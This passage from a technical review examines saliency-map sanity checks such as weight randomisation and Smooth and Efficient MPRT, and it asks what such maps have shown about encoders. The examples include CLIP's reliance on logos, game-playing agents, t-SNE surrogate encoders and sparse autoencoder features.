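The weight-randomisation test replaces all of a network's trained weights with random numbers and keeps the image fixed, unlike the faithfulness tests, which change the image and record how the network responds. This erases everything the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't depend on it. For classifiers, the plain gradient passes this test and Guided Backpropagation fails it. The result for the plain gradient may not hold for encoders, because some of the targets used for representations give recognisable maps even without training.

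### Replacing the weights from the top down

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for a trained classifier, replaced the weights of its last layer with random values and computed the map again. They then continued downwards, layer by layer, until no trained weights were left. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They also tested small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

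They compared the maps before and after randomising the weights, using four measures. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixel scores, one using the signs of the scores and one ignoring them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. The fourth correlates the edge directions in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they also compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

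The gradient map changed clearly as the weights were randomised, but the guided map did not change at any stage. For a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray, the guided maps of the trained and fully randomised networks were almost indistinguishable.

Adebayo and colleagues draw an explicit conclusion about SmoothGrad only in a related test with random labels. They trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. Its gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but its Guided Backpropagation map still marked most of the digit.

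For Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended heavily on whether the rank correlation was computed on signed or absolute values. It fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when the signs were kept, but stayed well above zero for absolute values, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several randomisation steps.

### Edges without any training

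An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness using only the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially the guided ones. To explain this, they analysed a network with a single convolutional filter, a ReLU at each position and an output that sums the ReLU values. That output is proportional to the mean activation of a one-filter encoder, so the example applies directly to the mean-gradient map.

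The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. Take a row of pixels $x_p$ and a filter that computes $-x_{p-1} + 2x_{p+1}$. In a flat area every unit is active, whatever the brightness, and every pixel scores $-1 + 2 = 1$. Where the row drops from 1 to 0.1, two units switch off, and the four pixels around the edge score $2, 2, -1, -1$. The map marks the edge even though nobody trained the filter. (This filter misses edges in the opposite direction, which other filters would catch.)

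### Random weights and representations

Bertolini and colleagues tested saliency maps for representations by randomising the weights of ResNet18, Inception V3 and AlexNet, all trained on ImageNet with labels. They tested the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the activations, and Grad-CAM, but not Guided Backpropagation or SmoothGrad.

Instead of comparing the maps of the trained and random networks directly, they use a noise score. This is the average absolute difference between the map of a real image $x$ and the map of an image made of random pixels, after rescaling both maps to the range from 0 to 1:

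$$N(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|A_i(x) - A_i(x_{\text{noise}})\bigr|.$$

The idea is that a network with an informative representation should respond differently to a photograph and to noise. They computed the score for maps at each layer of a trained and an untrained ResNet18, averaged over 50 images. As a reference, they compared the trained network's maps of two noise images.

The results depended on both the method and the depth of the layer:

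- For the plain gradient, the scores of the trained and untrained networks were well separated even in early layers.
- For the gradient times the activations, the scores were about the same in early layers and moved apart in deeper ones.
- For Grad-CAM, only the very deep layers separated the two networks.

The second result matches what Adebayo and colleagues found when they multiplied the gradient by the input. In early layers the activations still resemble the image, so multiplying by them makes the image appear in the map regardless of the weights.

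Different noise scores show that the two networks' maps differ, but equal scores don't show that the maps are the same. The trained network's maps could highlight the left half of every photograph and the untrained network's maps the right half, yet both could get the same score. Rescaling can also limit the score. If one extreme pixel sets the top of the scale and the rest of the map averages 0.05, the score can't exceed about 0.1, however different the maps are.

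The comparison of all three architectures used another score, the variance of the maps across latent dimensions. Inception V3 and ResNet18 came close to the maximum whether or not they were trained. Training had a large effect only on AlexNet, where the trained network had a much lower variance than the untrained one. A high variance is therefore poor evidence that an encoder has learned anything.

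In their most useful experiment for testing maps, they randomised one layer of ResNet18 at a time and measured the noise score and classification accuracy. Top-1 accuracy fell from 74.2% for the intact network to 63.7% with layer 12 randomised, 30.0% with layer 17 and 4.3% with layer 14. The noise score followed accuracy closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, eight of the twelve networks they list had an accuracy below 2%, so part of that correlation comes from ranking networks that hardly worked.

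### Noise can pass the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a map can change for bad reasons. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of zero and so get nearly the best possible score. A method that returned random numbers would pass.

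Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass this test. Suppose a map consists of a structure with variance 1, which stays the same when we randomise the weights, plus noise with variance 3, which is uncorrelated between the two networks. Ignoring $C_2$, the factor is $2/(4+4) = 0.25$. The map seems to have changed a great deal, although its structure hasn't changed. Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score can show whether randomisation has an effect, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

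Normalisation is another source of error. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled the maps using their extreme values, which can depend on a few pixels and vary a lot between methods. Binder and colleagues instead divide each map by the square root of its average squared value. Taking absolute values also matters, because it removes the sign changes that randomisation causes.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, separated the effect of the network from that of the input. When they left out the final multiplication in Integrated Gradients, by the difference between the input and a baseline, the maps of an Inception network looked random from the third step of randomisation onwards, and their SSIM was about half what it was with the multiplication. The rank correlations of the image maps fell to about zero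 after the first step in both cases, so SSIM and rank correlation gave different results for the same maps. With text, the maps changed with or without the multiplication.

### What a random network keeps

Binder and colleagues' second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no layer above can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry the signal around the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still strongly correlated with the original ones.

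Regions with strong activations will also usually dominate the output of the random layers. Suppose a unit receives two groups of activations through random weights, and the groups have the same number of activations but one is ten times as strong. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it in only about 3% of draws of the weights.

Binder and colleagues randomised all layers above layer 12 of a VGG-16 classifier and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish remained visible in all five random draws. They also explained the sum of the layer-12 activations, with no class involved, and the map resembled the class maps. This is encouraging for explaining encoders, because the map of an unlabelled layer already contains much of what a class map shows, but it also means that such a class map gives little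 information about the class.

These points explain why some similarity is legitimate, but they don't fully account for Guided Backpropagation's result. Its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, so trained lower layers or learned activations can't have preserved them. The noise objection doesn't apply either, because it concerns methods that pass the test too easily, and Guided Backpropagation fails it.

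Binder and colleagues do have some evidence for guided maps. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Blurring may have helped it, though, because guided maps mark edges, and blurring removes a lot from edges and texture but changes flat areas very little. In the retraining test described earlier, which replaced pixels with a constant value, guided maps did no better than a random ranking.

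### Does the choice of task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit. A map of a trained network should mark the digit, and a map of a random network may well mark it too, because there is nothing else to mark. The two maps then look alike even if the method works. Something similar could happen with ImageNet photographs of a single centred object.

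They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition. In another, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name only the object from a fixed group of five classes. In the examples they show, the plain gradient and the guided map both highlighted only the relevant object, while a random network's maps covered both.

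This shows that guided maps can depend on training, but not that they depend on which output we explain, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks. A network trained to ignore baboons may stop responding to them in its convolutional layers, and a guided map would then leave the baboon out whichever output we explained. The results are also only a handful of pictures, without similarity scores.

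### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) to deal with noise and the order in which layers are randomised. The first revised version, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image before comparing the trained and random networks. It also randomises from the input upwards, so trained lower layers can't pass their features to random upper ones.

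In the example above, averaging 50 copies with independent noise would reduce the noise variance from 3 to 0.06. The SSIM factor would rise from 0.25 to 0.94, which correctly shows that the structure hadn't changed. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies because using more changed their results little.

With real networks, similarity scores rose sharply for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad but barely changed for Guided Backpropagation, so noise had helped the first two methods in the original test. But the largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

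The second version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram and measures the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the map of the trained network and $\hat e$ that of the random one. The entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins. A random classifier is less certain about its classes, so Hedström and colleagues expect its map to become more complex too. They tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best.

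Efficient MPRT avoids the problem with SSIM but ignores pixel positions, so $q$ is zero if a map moves from the dog to the ball without changing its distribution of scores. The reasoning behind it also depends on class probabilities, which an encoder doesn't have. Smooth MPRT seems the better choice for representations, except with a cosine target, where averaging over noise removes most of the signal along with the noise.

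### What should happen with an encoder?

In a classifier, the test starts by randomising the class layer. The gradient of a class score is $J^T w_c$, so this step replaces the seed vector $w_c$ with a random one and leaves the encoder unchanged. An encoder has no class layer, so the test has to start with the encoder's last layer. For SimCLR, randomising the projection head would not change the maps, because the representation $h$ comes before it.

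Randomising the last layer also changes the representation's axes. As shown earlier, a rotation can completely change the mean-gradient map while leaving every distance between representations the same, so this map could pass the test just because the axes changed. One control is to multiply the trained representation by a random orthogonal matrix and see how much the map changes. The test is evidence that the map depends on what the encoder learned only if randomising the weights changes the map more than this control does. The self-weighted map and the root of summed squares don't need the control, since rotations leave them unchanged.

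Some similarity is expected because untrained networks can still produce non-trivial representations, as earlier work cited by Adebayo and colleagues showed for random convolutional networks. A random linear layer with 2,048 outputs typically changes squared distances by only about 3%, apart from a common scale. If we replace an encoder's last layer with such a layer, the root-of-squares map should therefore closely match the map of the layer below, and a method that gave a very different map would be wrong.

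The plain gradient may also do worse on this test for encoders than for classifiers. Nie and colleagues calculated that a random classifier's plain gradient is noise because positive and negative output weights cancel. With the mean-gradient target, every entry of the seed vector is $1/D$, so nothing cancels. For a random encoder with one convolutional layer, followed by ReLUs and an average over positions, the gradient at each image patch points almost in the direction of the patch. With 2,048 random filters of 3 by 3 colour pixels, the cosine between the two is typically about 0.98. The plain gradient then gives a recognisable picture without any clipping, much as Guided Backpropagation does for a random classifier. Deeper encoders may behave differently, especially with normalisation layers, but we can't assume that the gradient passes the test for this target because it passes for class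 scores.

The experiments described above all used networks trained with labels. For an encoder trained without them, it would help to measure how much both the map and the representation change at each step. The change in the representation could be measured by correlating the distances between many pairs of images before and after randomisation. If the distances stay almost the same, the map of a distance-based target should too. If the distances become unrelated but the map doesn't change, the map probably reflects the image or the architecture.

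### Changing the seed vector

The matching check, already proposed for guided maps, changes only the seed vector and keeps the encoder and image fixed. Mahendran and Vedaldi, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, found that some backpropagation methods give maps that hardly depend on which neuron they explain.

For two seeds $v$ and $v'$, the plain gradients provide a reference, since their similarity follows directly from the Jacobian:

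$$\cos\bigl(J^T v, J^T v'\bigr) = \frac{v^T J J^T v'}{\|J^T v\|\,\|J^T v'\|}.$$

A high value isn't always a fault. If the rows of $J$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, every seed gives a multiple of $(1, 1)$, because the encoder responds to only one pattern near this image. A high value is a warning sign when a method's maps stay almost the same even though the plain gradients differ widely.

The choice of seeds needs some care. Replacing a seed $v$ with $-v$ only flips the sign of the plain gradient, so a map of absolute values stays the same. For a ResNet-50 representation, a guided map is blank when all the seed's entries are negative. This would look like a large change, but the clipping rule alone causes it. For SmoothGrad, we should also repeat the calculation with the same seed and fresh noise. If the maps from two such runs have a cosine similarity of 0.60 and the maps from two different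 seeds have 0.58, the map hardly depends on the seed.

A method can pass one check and fail the other. The guided maps in Yona and Greenfeld's experiments changed with the network's training, but they might still be the same for every seed within one network. Fresh random noise for every map would pass both checks, so passing them is not enough to validate a method.

The coloured squares proposed earlier would make the seed check more informative, because we would know the right answer. Yona and Greenfeld's digits with added shapes would too, if we trained one encoder on them and derived separate concept vectors for the digit and the shape.

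## What have such maps revealed about encoders?

Researchers have used maps of representations to compare encoders, find shortcuts and interpret single latent dimensions. Most of these findings have more than one possible explanation. The convincing ones come from studies that followed up a map by changing the image or the encoder and measuring the effect.

### Encoders trained for different tasks

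Crabbé and van der Schaar trained three autoencoders on MNIST digits: one to reproduce the image, one to remove noise from it and one to fill in missing parts. They also trained a digit classifier and took its representation from the layer before the output. For each encoder, they computed maps of the test images using Gradient SHAP and the self-weighted target, then measured the correlation between the maps of different encoders. The table gives averages over five runs.

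| | Reproduce | Remove noise | Fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise | 0.39 | | |
| Fill in | 0.31 | 0.32 | |
| Classify | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

They conclude that encoders trained for different tasks respond to different parts of the image. The classifier's maps agree with the autoencoders' maps about as well as the autoencoders' maps agree with each other, so training with labels seems to change the maps no more than switching between label-free tasks does.

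The table doesn't compare two encoders trained for the same task from different random starting weights, which is the comparison we need most. If two noise-removing encoders also had a correlation of 0.4, the difference in task would not explain the low correlation. Gradient SHAP also samples at random, which lowers every correlation. If repeated maps of the same image from the same encoder had a correlation of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between two encoders would be measured as 0.4.

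The black background has the opposite effect. With a black baseline, Gradient SHAP gives every black pixel a score of zero for any encoder. Suppose the digit covers 20% of the image, and the two encoders' scores on it are unrelated but have the same positive mean and a standard deviation equal to that mean. The correlation over the whole image is then

$$\frac{0.2 - 0.2^2}{0.2\,(1+1) - 0.2^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.36} \approx 0.44.$$

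A correlation of 0.44 could come from two encoders whose saliency maps largely agree or from two whose maps match only on the blank background. Correlating the maps over only the digit's pixels would remove this ambiguity.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the encoders without gradients, by finding the training images whose representations were closest to that of each test image. The resulting importance scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.12 between encoders. This is more direct evidence that the representations differ, although it also needs a comparison between encoders trained on the same task. Correlations were only slightly lower for pairs that include the classifier (0.06 to 0.07) than for the others (0.10 to 0.12), with standard deviations of up to 0.04, though Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the classifier as clearly different from the autoencoders.

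### Do separate latent dimensions respond to separate regions?

Some variational autoencoders are designed to learn disentangled representations, in which each latent dimension follows one property of the image, such as an object's size. A constant $\beta$ in the training loss sets how strongly training encourages disentanglement. Crabbé and van der Schaar asked whether the latent dimensions of more disentangled encoders also respond to more distinct parts of the image.

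They trained 120 autoencoders on MNIST, with three latent dimensions each, and another 120 on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on black, with six. Half were $\beta$-VAEs and half were TC-VAEs, with $\beta$ set to 1, 5 or 10. They computed a separate Gradient SHAP map for each latent dimension, without the self-weighted target, and averaged the correlations between the maps over all pairs of dimensions.

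If disentanglement separated the regions, these correlations should fall as $\beta$ rises. They fell slightly on MNIST, where the rank correlation between $\beta$ and map similarity was $-0.15$, but rose on dSprites, where it was $+0.43$. If each figure covers all 120 autoencoders, a value as far from zero as $-0.15$ would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the MNIST result is compatible with no relationship, but the dSprites result is much too large to attribute to chance.

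Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that two properties can depend on the same pixels. A shape's position and its size can both be read from its edges. For a simple version, take a horizontal bar with its left edge at $a$ and its right edge at $b$, and an encoder that computes its position and width:

$$h_1 = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad h_2 = b - a.$$

This encoder is perfectly disentangled, but its two latent dimensions, position and width, both depend on both edges. Their gradients with respect to $(a, b)$ are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-1, 1)$. If we take absolute values and rescale the maps for display, they are identical. The signs distinguish them, since position rises when both edges move right and width rises when they move apart. But a user would have to know this already to recognise width in a map with one negative and one positive edge.

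Conversely, two latent dimensions can encode the same property even if their maps don't overlap. For example, one could measure the bar's width along its top row of pixels and the other along its bottom row. The region a map highlights is therefore poor evidence of what the latent dimension encodes.

The dSprites result may have other causes. The main analysis uses $\beta$ as a proxy for disentanglement, but a high $\beta$ can also cause an autoencoder to stop using some latent dimensions, which could change the average correlation between maps. Repeating the analysis with a direct measure of disentanglement, and only on dimensions that the decoder uses, would help separate the two effects.

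The individual maps were also hard to read. In one dSprites autoencoder, a latent dimension responded to the inside of one square but only to the edges of another. Crabbé and van der Schaar infer that combining the maps, as the self-weighted target does, loses no interpretable information about single dimensions. This inference is too strong, because in the bar example the two gradients add up to $(-0.5, 1.5)$, and nobody could recover the separate patterns for position and width from that sum.

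### Text, logos and people in the background

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that maps can expose a real fault. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for encoders that correctly place two images close together, but for an irrelevant reason. Their maps come from BiLRP rather than plain gradients. BiLRP divides the similarity of two images among pairs of their features. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025, but the numbers here are from the 2024 preprint.

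The first case concerns chest X-rays and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. For pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, BiLRP attributed much of the similarity to written annotations on the images. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 88.6%. But on the more varied of the two collections the X-rays came from, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19.

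The test set contained only 25 such patients from that collection, so 40% means ten people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 61%. Every COVID-19 case came from this collection, while the other collection supplied 2,552 of the 2,720 negative training images. A classifier could therefore do well just by recognising the collection from its annotations, scanner or cropping, and this could also explain the errors. The maps make the annotations a plausible cause, but the main results don't include a test with the text removed.

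Kauffmann and colleagues ran such a test on photographs. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, using representations from CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. SimCLR and Barlow Twins both learn from altered views of the same photograph. For two images of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of both images, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. For fish, the maps of all three models highlighted people instead of the fish. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the original test images and on altered test sets.

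| Encoder | Trucks | Logo added to every image | Fish | Only photographs with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP with text channels removed | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is convincing. The maps highlighted the logo for CLIP but not for the other two encoders, and adding the logo to every image lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for CLIP and at most 0.3 for the others. Removing the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text almost eliminated the drop in accuracy. Few other findings in this field are supported by maps, changes to the image and changes to the encoder, all with consistent results.

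The fish result is weaker because photographs with people may be harder in general, for example when a hand covers part of the fish. The encoder trained with labels also lost 2.0 points. Barlow Twins lost 5.5 points more than that encoder, SimCLR 1.6 more and CLIP 0.7 more. Kauffmann and colleagues also rebalanced the classes in this subset, which changes the test further.

They describe the three encoders as unresponsive to fish features. That is hard to reconcile with accuracies of 82% to 87% on 16 kinds of fish, where guessing would give about 6%. The background may help, but more likely the representations contain information about the fish that contributes little to the similarity. Suppose one latent dimension is 10 when a person is present and another is 1 for a particular fish. Two photographs that share both have a similarity of $10^2 + 1^2 = 101$, and less than 1% of that comes from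 the fish. But a linear classifier can give the first dimension no weight and the second a large weight.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins match crops of the same photograph, and a person in the centre often appears in both crops. CLIP matches images to text, so writing and faces are useful clues. These explanations are plausible, but CLIP also learned from different data (images with text from the internet). Separating the effects of method and data would require training several methods on the same images.

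### When the location is not enough

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a detector of manufacturing defects that has no encoder and compares the pixels of a new image directly with those of normal products. Its pixel maps mostly marked the defects, but some of the score came from the background, and the locations alone did not explain why. The researchers then rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and explained the score in terms of those patterns. Much of the background's contribution came from very fine detail.

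As this predicted, the detector did worse after a switch to a resizing method that smooths fine detail. It missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, although the images were arguably better. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. With a blur added at the input, the F1 score was 0.94 before the switch and 0.93 after.

We can do the same with the gradient of an encoder. If $x = Vc$, where the columns of the orthogonal matrix $V$ are the wave patterns and $c$ contains their strengths, the chain rule gives

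$$\nabla_c\, t = V^T J^T v.$$

This takes one extra multiplication after the usual backward pass. It could show whether an encoder responds to an object's fine texture or its overall shape, which a pixel map doesn't show, but it wouldn't identify the object.

### Agents that play games

Beylier and colleagues used the relevance maps described earlier, weighted by each neuron's contribution to the agent's output, to study how agents trained by trial and error change as they learn. They added up the scores within each object, such as the ball or the paddle, over a fixed set of 50 inputs. These maps explain only the parts of the representation that the agent uses to act.

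In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which store and replay past experience, ended up with about 60% of their total saliency score on the bricks. Agents trained with A2C and PPO, which do not, ended up with about 20%. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

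This experiment strongly supports the maps because it tested a specific prediction and included a control. In a further experiment with fewer stored experiences, the share for the bricks fell from about 60% to 25%, and DQN agents became less sensitive to the colour change, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Less dependence on the bricks could explain the greater robustness, but storing fewer experiences also changes training in other ways.

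The maps also suggested a weakness in simulated people that press buttons using artificial muscles. When the buttons stayed in place, the agents seemed to rely on signals from their joints and muscles. Agents trained with moving buttons had significantly higher saliency scores on the buttons in the image. But they also performed far worse, averaging $-4.5$ compared with 76.4, so the maps may partly reflect unfinished learning.

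The percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because they divide the total among chosen objects and leave out the background. In a custom version of Pong, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method all put more than 60% of their scores on the background. Beylier and colleagues prefer relevance propagation partly because it puts more of its scores on the objects, but this alone doesn't make it more accurate. It is more reassuring that the dependence of DQN and QR-DQN on the bricks also appeared with the other three methods.

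### Explaining a plot through a substitute encoder

Biologists often use t-SNE to turn measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional plot in which similar cells lie close together. The standard algorithm moves the points around directly and produces no function that we could apply to a new cell or differentiate. Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, therefore train an encoder $\hat f$ to reproduce the finished plot by minimising

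$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\|\hat f(x_i) - z_i\bigr\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ contains the measurements of cell $i$, $z_i$ is its position in the plot and $n$ is now the number of cells. They then apply Integrated Gradients to each coordinate of $\hat f$ and add the absolute values to get one score per gene. In one version, they also train a decoder to reconstruct the measurements, which shows which cells the plot represents poorly.

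In a plot of immune cells from melanoma patients, the highest-scoring genes for B cells included the known markers CD79B and MS4A1. Those for natural killer cells included the known markers NKG7 and GNLY, even though these cells didn't form a separate region of the plot. Jung and colleagues conclude that the plot preserves this information. But marker genes are by definition unusually active in their cell type, and Integrated Gradients multiplies each average gradient by the gene's difference from a baseline, so the same genes might rank highly with an untrained encoder. Ranking genes by activity alone would be a useful control.

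They also tested the method on small images of digits and compared its scores with importance scores from classifiers trained on labels. Its average correlation with Integrated Gradients scores for a neural classifier was 0.38, compared with roughly zero for two earlier methods of explaining such plots. Its average correlation with the importance scores of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was 0.36, compared with 0.11 and 0.04 for the earlier methods. The second comparison is stronger evidence because the random forest's scores don't come from Integrated Gradients. Still, agreement with a classifier shows that the method marks pixels useful for recognising digits, and t-SNE may have arranged the points using other pixels.

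Jung and colleagues warn that an encoder can reproduce the plot perfectly without using the same features as the original method. For example, if two genes always have equal activity in the data, an encoder that uses only the first fits as well as one that uses only the second, but each encoder's map assigns all the importance to the gene it uses. Training several encoders on the same plot would show how much the scores vary, though agreement between them wouldn't prove that t-SNE used the same genes.

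Like the mean-absolute map, the scores depend on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in a t-SNE plot. For example, if one gene has scores of $(1.2, 0)$ for the two coordinates and another has $(0.7, 0.7)$, their totals are 1.2 and 1.4, so the second ranks higher. Rotating the plot by 45 degrees changes the totals to about 1.70 and 0.99, which reverses the order. The root of the summed squares is 1.2 for the first gene and 0.99 for the second in both orientations.

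### Single features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a combination of a few active features chosen from a very large set. The hope is that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, which latent dimensions often don't. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained sparse autoencoders on the representations that a CLIP transformer computes for each patch of an image. The activation of feature $k$ is

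$$z_k = \max\bigl(w_k^T(h - b),\, 0\bigr),$$

where $w_k$ and $b$ are learned vectors. When the feature is active, its gradient with respect to the image is $J^T w_k$, so the sparse autoencoder supplies the seed vector that an encoder without labels lacks. When it is inactive, the gradient is zero, and the map can't show what kept the feature from activating.

Han and colleagues show that interpreting such features by the patches where they are most active, as people usually do, can mislead, because a transformer's attention layers move information between patches. One feature, which they call "despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but the map traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found that up to about 14% were active in places that didn't match the source of the activation.

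An insertion test on the maps restored patches of a blank image in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. Activation returned much faster when the maps set the order than when the patches where the feature was most active were restored first. A version of relevance propagation adapted to attention layers did best, ahead of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The test measures the response of the feature being explained, but mostly blank images are unnatural inputs.

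The same calculation works for text. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) starts with importance scores $\psi$ for the features of a sparse autoencoder inside a language model and propagates them back to the input tokens. If $J_z$ is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the hidden layer, the result is $J^T J_z^T \psi$, so the seed vector is $J_z^T \psi$. The map therefore depends on how the user obtained $\psi$ as well as on the encoder.

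### Concepts, later classifiers and side-by-side maps

Even a correct map of a single feature doesn't establish what the feature represents. Han and colleagues describe a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. A map that marks all three would fit "roaring", "face" or "animal" equally well. Changing one property at a time, such as closing the mouth while leaving the rest of the face unchanged, could separate these possibilities. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) instead changes the representation along a feature's direction and turns the result back into an image. The paper reports that the visible changes help to distinguish features whose activations look alike.

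A map of the representation also doesn't show what a later classifier will use. That depends on $J^T w_c$, and the weights $w_c$ don't exist until someone trains the classifier. CLIP's response to logos caused errors because logos were useful for recognising garbage trucks in the training images. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs might give the latent directions that respond to logos almost no weight. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders in language models, where the size of a feature's activation alone doesn't determine its influence on the output. If developers continue training the encoder for the new task, $J$ changes and the old map may no longer apply.

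Comparing two encoders by looking at a few of their maps is especially unreliable, because maps also vary with the image, the random starting weights and the colour scale. Beylier and colleagues used a better design, in which they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms and compared the differences between algorithms with the differences among agents trained in the same way. The separation between algorithms ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the four games, where 0 is no separation and 1 is complete separation. The MNIST study could use the same design, with several encoders for each task. Beylier and colleagues also cite earlier work on game-playing agents, which found that researchers had tested only 7% of the claims they based on saliency maps.
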